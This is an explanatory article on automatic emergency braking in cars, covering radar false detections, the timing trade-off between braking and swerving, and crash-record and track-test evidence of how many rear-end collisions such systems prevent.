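Tesla dealt with bridges and signs by recording where they were. At first, its cars would note the positions of stationary radar objects without acting on them. The software would also compare when it would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a whitelist, a map of objects for which its cars should not brake.

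Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently based on radar alone. They would brake at full force only when the system calculated about a 99.99% chance of a collision. Tesla acknowledged that the braking might come too late to avoid the crash, but expected it to reduce the impact speed greatly.

A whitelist works well for permanent structures on busy roads, but it cannot help with a can that recently fell from a truck or a bridge that no car in the fleet has passed. It can also cause missed detections. If a car has stopped directly under a whitelisted bridge, the radar measures about the same distance and the same closing speed for both, so the software may attribute the car's echo to the bridge. Tesla published no error rates with the plan.

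### Recognising objects from their echoes

A computer can learn to recognise harmless objects from their echoes, instead of ruling out particular kinds of clutter. *DeepHybrid*, a 2022 study by Cozma, Morgan and colleagues at Bosch, tested this on objects that a car can safely drive over.

The researchers drove a car with a prototype radar towards various objects on a test track, braking just before impact. The objects included eight types of parked car, moving pedestrian and cyclist dummies, and pieces of metal small enough to pass between the wheels, such as a drinks can. This gave 573 tracks of cars, 689 of metal objects, 223 of pedestrians and 178 of two-wheelers. They trained a neural network on 70% of the data to sort objects into these four classes, and tested it on 20%. The network classified each object from a single measurement lasting 16 milliseconds.

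A network that used only the range-Doppler map near the object averaged 84.2% accuracy across the four classes. Adding the radar cross-section of each reflection raised accuracy to 89.9%. Radar cross-section alone gave only 61.4%, which confirms that the strength of an echo is a poor guide to what produced it.

Most of the errors involved the dummies. Accuracy was 87.4% for pedestrians and 77% for two-wheelers, and the network often confused the two. This matters less than mistaking either for a can, because both require braking. The overall average implies an accuracy of about 98% for cars and metal objects. At 25 measurements a second, a 2% error rate would mean a wrong answer every two seconds on average. Combining several measurements would remove many of these errors, but not those that recur because a particular object has a misleading echo.

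Performance on real roads would probably be worse. The researchers drove towards each object several times and put each approach entirely in either the training or the test data, so the network may have been tested on the same can it was trained on. The experiment also included no bridges or guardrails.

More recent work has achieved higher accuracy on an easier problem. Ham, Nafornita and colleagues (2025), in *Grid Search and Genetic Algorithm Optimization of Neural Networks*, classified moving cars, pedestrians and cyclists in city traffic with about 97.4% accuracy. Their network relies heavily on speed, acceleration and other features of movement, which cannot distinguish a stopped car from a sign. The researchers suggest developing features that depend less on movement.

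### Imaging radar

Imaging radar addresses the problem more directly by measuring the vertical angle of each echo. It has antennas spaced vertically as well as horizontally, and it finds the vertical angle the same way as the horizontal one, by comparing the echo's phase between antennas. Researchers also call it 4D radar because it measures distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and closing speed.

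On a flat road, measuring an object's vertical angle is often enough to distinguish a bridge from a car. At 70 m, the underside of a bridge 4.5 m above the radar is 3.7 degrees above the horizontal, while a car's bumper is roughly level with the radar. At 150 m, the angle to the bridge falls to 1.7 degrees, so the radar needs finer vertical resolution to distinguish the two.

The computer must also account for the shape of the road. A stopped car 70 m up a 5% slope is 3.5 m higher than a car at the bottom, or about 2.9 degrees above the horizontal, which is less than a degree below the bridge in the previous example. A bridge over a dip is even harder to distinguish from an obstacle because it is at the height of the approaching car. An accurate vertical angle cannot rule out a collision unless the system also detects that the road descends.

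Vertical measurements are still imprecise. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, a review mainly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, report that the size of the antenna array and its calibration both limit accuracy. Imaging radars also return far fewer points than lidar, and the points are unevenly spread, so they may miss much of an object's surface. These radars still pick up clutter and ghosts as well. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) calls strong clutter from road surfaces, guardrails and nearby vehicles a critical challenge, and proposes combining two imaging radars to give the computer more information.

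Better resolution does not remove the detection threshold's trade-off between false alarms and missed objects either. *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) finds that the usual thresholding methods have difficulty removing false alarms in complex surroundings while keeping the echoes from real objects.

Some researchers therefore train neural networks to do the filtering. CORENet, a system described in the review by Wu and colleagues, trains on recordings made with radar and lidar together. The lidar shows which radar echoes came from real surfaces, and the network learns to keep those and discard the rest. Once trained, it needs only the radar. Other networks fill in missing points, and one produces six to ten times as many as the radar measured. The extra points are predictions, so a mistake could add an obstacle that is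 not there.

A network trained on one radar may also work poorly with another. Manufacturers use different antennas, signals and thresholds, and a network can learn the peculiarities of one device instead of general features of the road. Wu and colleagues recommend testing each method on several radars. Many networks receive only the echoes that passed the detection threshold. Others use the full grid of measurements, which includes weaker echoes but depends even more on the particular radar.

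### Deliberately caused false detections

People can also cause false detections on purpose. In *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), the security researcher Bruce Schneier describes how a team at Ben-Gurion University fooled driver-assistance cameras with images shown for a fraction of a second. The team also developed a countermeasure that checks an apparent object's depth, lighting and surroundings before accepting it as real. The attacks were on cameras, not radar, and the team did not test them on cars that combine several types of sensor. Requiring a second type of sensor to agree should make such deception harder, but the system can then miss a real obstacle if either sensor fails to detect it.

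## Why is the decision to brake easier at low speed?

When the radar correctly detects a stopped car in the lane, the system still has to decide whether to brake, because the driver may be about to steer around it. At low speed, the system can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the car by swerving and still stop in time. At higher speeds, it can prevent the collision only by braking while the driver could still swerve.

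### The last point to brake

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. The last point to brake is therefore:

distance = v²/2a

time to collision = v/2a

At the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, the time to collision is half the time the car takes to stop, because it is calculated as if the car kept a constant speed. Doubling the speed doubles both times and quadruples the stopping distance.

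### The last point to steer

To swerve around an obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance w before it gets there. With a steady sideways acceleration a_y, it moves ½a_y t² in t seconds. The last point to steer is therefore:

time to collision = √(2w/a_y)

Speed does not appear in this formula. A faster car covers more road during the swerve, but it takes no longer to move 2 m sideways, because tyre grip limits a_y to about the same value at 120 km/h as at 50 km/h.

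The formula underestimates how long a swerve takes at very low speeds, where a car cannot turn sharply enough to reach the sideways acceleration it assumes. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car at 10 to 120 km/h and found that swerving took longest at the lowest speeds for this reason. Braking therefore has an even greater advantage at those speeds than the formula implies.

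### The crossing speed

The table below is for a stationary obstacle. It assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and a 2 m swerve at 7 m/s², which is close to the limit of the tyres. The last column gives the speed at which the car hits the obstacle if it starts braking fully only at the last point where it could still steer around it.

| Speed | Last point to brake | Last point to steer | Impact speed after waiting |
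|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s (4.3 m) | 0.76 s (6.3 m) | no collision |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s (12 m) | 0.76 s (10.5 m) | 18 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.39 s (31 m) | 0.76 s (17 m) | 54 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 2.08 s (69 m) | 0.76 s (25 m) | 96 km/h |

At 30 km/h, a driver can no longer avoid an obstacle by swerving once it is less than 6.3 m away. The system can wait another quarter of a second after that point and still stop in time. It may brake just before the driver would have, but the driver would have had to brake just as hard.

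At 120 km/h, the system has to start braking 1.3 seconds before the last moment when the driver could still steer around the vehicle ahead. Some drivers will be about to change lanes then, as people often do when they come up behind a slower vehicle, and braking hard in those cases would be a false positive.

The two points coincide at a speed of:

crossing speed = 2a√(2w/a_y)

With these values, the crossing speed is about 44 km/h, but other assumptions give different results. *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) gives around 50 km/h for an obstacle 2 m wide. *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving* (Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues) gives 72 km/h for a swerve of 3.6 m, about the width of a lane, with slightly stronger braking.

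A car that is only partly in the way is easier to steer around. In simulations by Esquer and colleagues, a driver directly behind a stationary car could wait longer to brake than to steer and still avoid a crash at speeds up to 50 km/h, but from 60 km/h they could wait longer to steer. When the cars overlapped by only half their width, the driver could wait longer to steer even at 50 km/h. In the simple model, halving the swerve to 1 m means that steering can be left later than braking at any speed above 31 km/h.

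If the vehicle ahead is moving, the time available to brake depends on the closing speed. A car doing 120 km/h behind a truck doing 80 km/h is closing at 40 km/h, so the last point to brake is 0.69 seconds before impact, just after the last point to steer. Emergency braking can therefore prevent some motorway collisions without taking away the driver's chance to swerve. A stationary queue on the same motorway is much harder to deal with because the car closes on it at the full 120 km/h.

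### Mitigation and avoidance

Engineers distinguish collision avoidance, in which the car does not hit the obstacle, from collision mitigation, in which it hits the obstacle at a lower speed. If a system waits for the last point to steer and v is above the crossing speed v_c, the impact speed is:

impact speed = √(v(v − v_c))

Braking then removes a fraction v_c/v of the car's kinetic energy before impact. This is 87% at 50 km/h, 54% at 80 km/h and 36% at 120 km/h. Late braking can make a collision much less severe, but it helps less at higher speeds.

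Jansson and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo, designed their system to make crashes less severe rather than prevent every one, because they considered avoiding false braking more important. The system braked only when it calculated that no action by the driver could prevent the crash.

The researchers tested the system by driving a Volvo V70 into an inflatable car. From speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, the system slowed the car by 10 to 17 km/h, although a perfect system would have stopped it from 30 km/h. The brakes built up pressure slowly and decelerated the car at only 5 to 7 m/s², and the radar and laser sensors both stopped detecting the target within the last 10 m. The researchers estimated that brakes that quickly reached 10 m/s² would have cut the speed by about another 10 km/h.

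The original 2020 version of the United Nations regulation for cars required a car to avoid a stationary vehicle from speeds up to 40 km/h, but allowed an impact at up to 25 km/h from 50 km/h and up to 35 km/h from 60 km/h. The simple model gives a similar pattern. If the car waits to brake until the last point at which the driver could steer around the vehicle, it hits at 18 km/h from 50 km/h and at 31 km/h from 60 km/h.

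The limit depends on how late a driver can still avoid the collision, as well as on the brakes. According to *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (Seiniger, 2021), a presentation from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, drivers can avoid a collision until about one second before impact in a car and two seconds in a truck. A truck's system can therefore brake earlier without interrupting a swerve that would have worked. The newer UN rule for trucks over 8 tonnes requires them to avoid collisions at closing speeds up to 70 km/h.

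Some current cars brake before the last point at which steering could still avoid a crash. AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024) reports that three of four newer cars avoided a dummy car from 45 mph (72 km/h). To stop from that speed at 8 m/s², a car must start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise hit, which is half a second before the last point to steer. None of the three avoided the dummy car from 55 mph.

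These systems still tend to brake late and hard. *Will it stop?* (2026), a study of production cars, found that deceleration during emergency braking rose from about 2 to more than 5 m/s² with little change in the time to collision. Adaptive cruise control sometimes began to brake gently more than 3.6 seconds before impact. The audible warning came about one second before emergency braking, so an attentive driver had some time to respond.

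### Delay and wet roads

So far the calculations assume that the brakes reach full force at once. Seiniger, in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, describes the simple model behind recent UN braking requirements, which allows for the time the brakes take to build up:

avoidable speed = 2μg(T − ½t_b)

Here μ is the friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the time to collision when braking starts, and t_b is the build-up time. The model subtracts only half the build-up time because the car brakes at half strength, on average, while the force rises.

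Suppose the brakes take half a second to build up to 8 m/s². A system that starts braking 0.76 seconds before impact, the last moment when the driver could still steer clear, can then avoid a collision only at speeds up to 29 km/h, instead of the 44 km/h possible if the brakes acted instantly. Steering also takes time to take effect. If this adds 0.1 seconds, as Ackermann and colleagues assume, the system can start braking 0.1 seconds earlier, and the maximum speed rises to about 35 km/h.

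A car travels farther during the same delay at higher speeds. In a quarter of a second, it covers 2 m at 30 km/h and 8 m at 120 km/h.

A slippery road affects braking more than steering. If the grip falls by half, the last point to brake moves from 0.87 to 1.74 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, while the last point to steer moves only from 0.76 to 1.07 seconds. The crossing speed, above which a driver can still steer clear after it is too late to brake, falls to 31 km/h.

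To stop in time on a slippery road, the system would have to brake earlier, so it would need to estimate the grip before braking. If it waits until the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. According to Seiniger, the UN rule for heavy vehicles does not require systems to adapt their braking to low grip. Volvo Cars tells owners in *Collision warning system* that slippery roads may reduce the system's ability to avoid a collision.

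### Predicting the path

Braking earlier also means predicting further ahead. In the example, the system needs to predict the next half second and 4 m of road at 30 km/h, but the next two seconds and 69 m at 120 km/h.

Errors in the predicted path grow quickly over this distance. Engineers describe how sharply a path bends by its curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. An error in the curvature moves the predicted path sideways by:

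sideways error = ½ × curvature error × distance²

A curvature error of 0.001 per metre is the difference between a straight road and a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km. It shifts the predicted path by 7 cm at 12 m, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, and by 2.4 m at 69 m, the stopping distance from 120 km/h.

If the computer calculates curvature by dividing the yaw rate by the car's speed, a given yaw-rate error causes a smaller curvature error at higher speed. The resulting error in the predicted path still grows about fourteenfold between the stopping distance from 50 km/h and the stopping distance from 120 km/h. For a yaw-rate error of half a degree per second, it rises from about 5 cm to 63 cm.

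Designers can choose between measurements of yaw rate and steering angle. The documentation for Autoware's *autonomous emergency braking*, part of an open-source package for self-driving cars, describes yaw-rate measurements as usually accurate but affected by vibration. The steering angle is less noisy, but it can have a constant offset.

Even with perfect measurements, the system could not reliably predict what the driver is about to do. At the last point to brake, the car is 0.52 seconds from the obstacle at 30 km/h and 2.08 seconds from it at 120 km/h. If the driver steers gently, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car moves only 14 cm to the side in that time at 30 km/h, but 2.2 m at 120 km/h, which is enough to clear the obstacle. An ordinary lane change that begins this late can therefore still prevent a collision at motorway speed.

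### Predicting other road users

The vehicle ahead can also change speed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, when the one in front brakes at 7 m/s². At that instant the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, yet the cars will collide in 2.1 seconds if the second driver does nothing. Some systems therefore use an "enhanced" time to collision, which accounts for changes in speed.

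Jansson and colleagues simulated a similar case with the same gap and deceleration. Their system reduced the impact speed by about 10 to 20 km/h at low speeds, but responded too late to reduce it at higher speeds.

If the vehicle ahead slows gently, the driver behind can still wait longer to brake than to steer, because they only have to match its speed, not stop. In one case that Esquer and colleagues examined, both cars were travelling at 50 km/h, 12 m apart, when the car ahead began to brake at 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²). The driver behind could wait 3.0 seconds before braking but only 2.6 seconds before steering.

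People on foot are harder to predict because they can stop quickly. The same researchers assumed that a pedestrian needs about 1 m to stop, so they did not let the system act until the person was within 1 m of the side of the car's path. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers that metre in 0.7 seconds.

For a pedestrian running at 8 km/h towards the middle of the car's front, full braking could then prevent the collision only at car speeds up to 40 km/h, and swerving could not prevent it at any speed. The system has longer to respond to a walking pedestrian who would be struck three-quarters of the way across the front of the car, and braking could prevent that collision even from 100 km/h.

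### Calculating the threat

The simplest way to decide when to brake is to set fixed thresholds for the time to collision. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes a system that requests a deceleration of 3 m/s² when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, 6 m/s² below 1.6 seconds and 10 m/s² below 0.7 seconds.

A fixed time-to-collision threshold can be unnecessarily early at low speed and too late at high speed, because braking time increases with speed. At 30 km/h, a car is still 13 m from the obstacle when the time to collision reaches 1.6 seconds, three times the distance it needs to stop at 8 m/s². At 120 km/h, it is 53 m away and needs 69 m.

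A system can instead compare the time to collision with the time the car needs to brake or steer. Ackermann and colleagues calculate:

time to brake = time to collision − v/2a

time to steer = time to collision − √(2w/a_y) − 0.1 s

Each value is the time left before that maneuver can no longer prevent the collision. A system that brakes when the time to brake reaches zero will avoid the collision if its estimates are right, but above the crossing speed it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to swerve.

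Lööf Wettervik and Mattsson (2025) used two related measures, the brake threat number and the steer threat number, in their thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid the collision divided by the most the car can achieve. The steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. A value of one means that only the hardest possible braking or steering can avoid the collision.

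When a car travelling at 72 km/h is 30 m from a stopped car, the brake threat number is 0.83 and the steer threat number is 0.25. The driver could avoid the collision by braking very hard or swerving quite gently. A system that used only the brake threat number would classify this as an emergency, while one that also used the steer threat number would not brake yet.

These measures treat braking and steering separately and reduce the obstacle to a width and a distance. Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg (2010), in *Model-Based Threat Assessment for Avoiding Arbitrary Vehicle Collisions*, developed a more general method. It represents the driver's car as a rectangle and the object as a polygon that can move, turn and change shape. It estimates every way the driver could avoid the object by steering, braking or accelerating. The system brakes when none of these options remains, as *Corridor-Based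 Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) explains in its review of threat measures.

The researchers evaluated the method in detailed simulations and on data from real traffic and staged collisions on a test track. In rear-end collisions, it timed the braking better than conventional methods did, probably in part because it models how a car responds to the steering wheel. A system that assumes instant sideways acceleration overestimates how long the driver can still swerve to avoid a collision, so it brakes too late.

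Other methods calculate the probability of a collision. Jansson and colleagues predicted a range of possible positions for each vehicle at several moments over the next 1.5 seconds, and the range widened for later moments. The probability of a collision at each moment was the share of these possibilities in which the two vehicles overlapped. If the system brakes only when the probability reaches one, it waits as long as the vehicles could plausibly avoid each other, so uncertain predictions delay braking.

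Designers also have to decide whose actions to consider. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) compared several algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. One braked hard only if neither the driver nor the cyclist could avoid the crash by swerving, while another ignored what the cyclist might do. The first may have to wait longer before braking, because the cyclist might still be able to swerve clear when the driver can't.

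### Would the driver really swerve?

The reason to wait is that the driver might still swerve successfully, but many drivers could not. Esquer and colleagues simulated lane changes that were meant to be feasible for skilled drivers, with the steering wheel turning at up to 1,200 degrees per second. If an ordinary driver achieves only half the sideways acceleration in the worked example, the last moment to steer moves from 0.76 to 1.07 seconds before impact. A system that braked at that moment could avoid collisions from up to 62 km/h, and would slow a car travelling at 80 km/h to 38 km/h by impact, instead of 54 km/h.

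A distracted driver also needs time to react. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 0.7 seconds for a human to notice the need to brake and respond. If steering takes as long, a driver who has not noticed the obstacle 1.46 seconds before impact can no longer swerve in time. A system that detected that the driver had not noticed could wait until then to brake and still avoid a collision from about 84 km/h, or about 69 km/h if the braking force took half a second to build up.

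In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Automotive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Brännström found that a system that classifies the driver as distracted could intervene earlier without significantly increasing the risk of unnecessary braking. The benefit depends on classifying attention correctly, because an attentive driver also looks away from the road ahead when checking a mirror before changing lanes.

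Traffic in the next lane or a barrier beside the road may also leave the driver no room to swerve. A system that waits until the last point to steer can then no longer stop in time. Ackermann and colleagues therefore designed a system that checks, at the last point to brake, whether the adjacent lane will be free. If it will be, the system waits and then swerves automatically at the last point to steer. If not, it brakes at once.

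In one simulation, a car travelling at 100 km/h approached one doing 25 km/h in the same lane, with another car in the lane to the left. When the car on the left was doing 120 km/h, it left enough room, so the system waited 1.2 seconds and then steered. When that car was doing 150 km/h, the system predicted that it would block the left lane and braked immediately, even though that lane still had room at that moment. An AEB system that cannot steer could use the same check to decide whether to wait for the driver.

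The check requires rear-facing as well as forward-facing radars. The simulation assumed that the system could detect everything relevant and that the other cars kept a constant speed. According to Seiniger, emergency braking systems typically have incomplete information about the scene and cannot reliably determine what the driver intends. He concludes that braking is safe once the driver can no longer steer clear, which is the principle behind the late systems. A system that brakes earlier needs better evidence that the driver will not or cannot swerve.

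### Limits that better radar would not remove

Better sensors can help the system brake earlier, for example by measuring how far the obstacle extends into the lane or by confirming that the next lane is occupied. But even a perfect radar would not show whether the driver is about to change lanes, and it would not change the crossing speed, which depends on the brakes, the tyres and the width of the obstacle.

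Radar works better at short distances, where echoes are stronger and the beam is narrower. This adds to the other advantages of low speed, because a slower car can get closer to an obstacle before it has to brake.

However, low speed does not guarantee fewer false alarms. Jansson and colleagues also drove their test car in city and motorway traffic with the automatic braking disconnected, and recorded when the system would have braked. The false decisions occurred mainly at low speeds, when many objects were close to the front of the car. They seemed to come from faulty measurements, detections of objects that were not there, and errors when the system began to track an object. The researchers found no case of a clearly wrong decision about an object that the system had already tracked for several measurements.

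## How many collisions does it prevent?

AEB prevents about half of police-reported rear-end crashes. In track tests at 30 mph (48 km/h), cars with AEB avoid a larger share of collisions, which is consistent with the common claim that AEB prevents most low-speed collisions. Crash records cannot confirm that claim because police reports often omit the cars' actual speeds.

### Track tests

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* describes tests of four popular 2022 models: a Chevrolet Equinox, a Ford Explorer, a Honda CR-V and a Toyota RAV4. Each car drove in daylight towards a stationary dummy car directly ahead. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver did not brake.

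At 30 mph the cars avoided the dummy in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, they slowed by an average of 86%, to about 4 mph, before hitting it. At 40 mph (64 km/h) they avoided the dummy in only 6 of 20 runs and hit it at about 15 mph on average in the rest. Stopping from 40 mph takes almost 80% more distance than from 30 mph.

If the runs were independent, 17 successes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of 62% to 97%, and 6 in 20 with a rate of 12% to 54%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop between the two speeds. But the same four cars made all the runs, so the results are weaker evidence about other models than the number of runs suggests.

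AAA also staged intersection crashes in which the test car either met a dummy approaching at right angles or turned left in front of an oncoming one. The cars hit the dummy in every run, without slowing down first. In an earlier AAA test of a partial head-on crash, two of three cars neither warned the driver nor braked in any run.

These failures matter because right-angle crashes and turns across oncoming traffic are common. They caused 43% of the injuries in AAA's analysis of American crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, compared with 36% for rear-end crashes. The analysis left out crashes in which the striking car had skidded or left the road. A claim about "most collisions" at low speed can therefore apply only to rear-end collisions.

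Newer cars can avoid hitting a stationary car from higher speeds. In AAA's 2024 tests, three of four did so from 45 mph. *NHTSA's 2014 Automatic Emergency Braking Test Track Evaluations* (Forkenbrock and Snyder, 2015) reports that none of the four cars tested a decade earlier met all of NHTSA's draft targets for braking without driver input.

### Crash records

The largest studies of crash records come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. The non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the data and gives the carmakers only anonymised totals.

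PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that vehicles with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles without it (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023, and 7.7 million vehicles appeared in both.

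The researchers did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they compared how often vehicles hit the one ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. AEB should reduce the first kind of crash but not the second, and a vehicle that spends more time on the road has more chances of being in either. Statisticians call this method quasi-induced exposure. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

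reduction = 1 − (A₁/B₁) ÷ (A₀/B₀)

A is the number of crashes in which the vehicle hit the one ahead, and B is the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The subscript 1 means vehicles with AEB and 0 means vehicles without it.

Vehicles with AEB hit the vehicle ahead in 115,248 crashes and were hit from behind in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. For vehicles without AEB, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. These raw counts imply that AEB reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead by 58%. The published figure is 49% because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

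Every vehicle with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the 49% includes crashes that drivers avoided by reacting to the warning before the car needed to brake by itself.

AEB has improved over time, with the reduction rising from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023, a statistically significant difference. The crash records end in September 2023, so they do not cover the newest systems. IIHS reports that manufacturers have responded to the harder test it introduced in 2024, and current cars may well prevent a larger share of crashes.

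Earlier studies gave similar results. AAA cites an IIHS study of six makes in 22 states, which found 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes from 2010 to 2015. The first PARTS study, in 2022, also found a reduction of about 50%, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. That study covered about 47 million vehicles and more than 12 million crashes in 13 states. FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that an IIHS study of 25 states between 2017 and 2020 found a smaller reduction of 43% for pickup trucks.

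The agreement between PARTS and IIHS is reassuring because carmakers, who have an interest in a good result, take part in PARTS, while insurers fund IIHS. The pickup study also measured exposure differently, counting crashes per registered vehicle per year.

### Differences between drivers and cars

Cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less often for other reasons too. Their drivers may also differ. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a follow-up based on the same kind of records, drivers aged 14 to 24 made up 24% of those who hit the vehicle ahead, but only 12% of those who were hit from behind. If young people are less likely to drive cars with AEB, a simple comparison makes AEB look more effective than it is, because older people drive more carefully.

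The researchers used a statistical model to account for the driver's age and sex, alcohol or drugs, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, type of vehicle and model year, among other things. The model cannot account for everything, and drivers who chose to pay for AEB may be more cautious than others of the same age in the same type of car.

Recent cars are also harder to study because so many have AEB that few similar cars without it remain for comparison. For model years from 2020 onwards, the researchers assumed that crash rates would have kept falling without AEB at the same pace as among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019. They attributed only the additional reduction to AEB. If other safety improvements sped up after 2019, this method overestimates AEB's effect.

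The confidence interval does not account for such errors. It is narrow because the study included more than 580,000 front-to-rear crashes, and a large sample reduces random error but not error caused by differences between the two groups of drivers.

The comparison crashes could also bias the estimate, because a car that brakes hard may be more likely to be hit from behind. This would make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB raised that risk by 5%, for example, a true reduction of 46% would appear as 49%. PARTS checked its method with a separate analysis that used the actual mileage of individual vehicles. NHTSA gives the resulting estimate as 50%, against 48% for the method based on crashes alone, so any such bias is probably small. The check cannot rule out bias from differences between drivers, because mileage does not measure how carefully people drive.

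### Injuries and deaths

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect on front-to-rear crashes of different severity.

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction, all model years | 95% confidence interval | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
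| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The reduction is larger for injury crashes than for all crashes, probably because AEB can prevent an injury without preventing the crash. A car that would have hit at 30 mph may hit at 10 mph instead, without injuring anyone. In the study's data, this is one fewer injury crash and looks the same as a crash that never happened.

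AEB has less effect on the most serious crashes. PARTS suggests these crashes more often involve very high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances the systems are not designed to handle. Serious crashes also make up less than 1% of the front-to-rear crashes in the study, so the estimate is less precise, and the apparent improvement in newer cars could be due to chance. There were too few fatal crashes for a reliable estimate of the effect on deaths alone.

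Police officers at the scene, not doctors, judged how badly people were hurt. Some injuries therefore probably ended up in the wrong category.

### Speed limits

In its January 2025 study, PARTS found that AEB was less effective than average on roads with speed limits of 25 to 34 mph, and even less effective where the limit was below 25 mph. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AEB works best at low speed.

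The speed limit is a poor guide to how fast one vehicle is closing on another, so this result does not show that AEB works worse at low speed. Many front-to-rear crashes on fast roads may happen at low closing speeds, for example in heavy traffic, and these are easier for AEB to prevent.

Slow roads also tend to have more intersections, where AEB was less effective in the same study. Vehicles there turn, stop and pull out, which makes their movements harder to predict. The researchers examined each condition separately, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the speed limit itself.

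Underreporting could also contribute, because many minor collisions on slow streets are never reported to the police, whether or not the car has AEB. If AEB is especially good at preventing these collisions, police records leave out much of its benefit there.

The injury study found no clear difference between speed limits for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Overall, the crash records don't show whether AEB works best at low speed. The evidence that it does comes from track tests and the physics of braking.

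Most of the harm from rear-end crashes would remain even if automatic emergency braking prevented every one on slow roads. The table shows where people were hurt or killed in the rear-end crashes that AAA analysed.

| Speed limit | Share of rear-end injuries | Share of rear-end deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph or less | 5% | 1% |
| 30–35 mph | 22% | 8% |
| 40–45 mph | 34% | 18% |
| 50–55 mph | 13% | 27% |
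| 60 mph or more | 12% | 45% |
| None or unknown | 14% | 1% |

Roads with limits of 35 mph or less accounted for 27% of the injuries but only 9% of the deaths. Nearly three-quarters of the deaths occurred where the limit was 50 mph or more. Rear-end crashes accounted for 36% of injuries but only 8% of the deaths AAA analysed.

### Why road results are lower than track results

The four cars in AAA's tests avoided 85% of collisions at 30 mph, the slower of the two test speeds, while AEB prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes on the road. Much of this gap may be because road crashes include faster ones. If road crashes were split evenly between the two test speeds, the same cars would avoid about 58% of them. This is only an illustration, because real crashes involve a much wider range of speeds.

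AEB's effectiveness also depends on the obstacle. The track tests used a dummy passenger car squarely in the lane. PARTS found that AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, although the study included relatively few such crashes. A vehicle standing at the side of the road is also difficult for AEB because it may be only partly in the car's path. *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets* describes AEB as inconsistent in such situations.

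Automatic emergency braking can have less time to respond to a moving vehicle than to a stationary one in plain view. When a car cuts in close ahead and then brakes, the system has to detect it, establish that it is in the lane and respond within a second or two, whereas the dummy in a track test is in the lane from the start.

PARTS also found that AEB was less effective in the dark, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry. In the 2026 study, vehicles with AEB appeared more often than expected in front-to-rear crashes on ice, snow and mud, but results on wet roads were similar to those on dry roads. Poor grip or snow or dirt on the sensors could explain this.

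But snow and ice cannot explain much of the overall gap, because about 98% of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads. Even if AEB had no effect in the remaining 2%, the overall figure would fall by only about one percentage point. Half of the vehicles in the matched data crashed in Florida or Texas, so winter conditions would matter more in colder places. Bends also reduce effectiveness, but about 89% of the front-to-rear crashes happened on straight roads.

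Drivers' behavior makes track and road results harder to compare. The driver does nothing in a track test, so every run would end in a collision without AEB, whereas drivers on the road prevent most potential collisions by braking in time. The remaining crashes are likely to include a higher share of difficult cases, in which something happened suddenly or the road was slippery. A driver may also override the system at the last moment.

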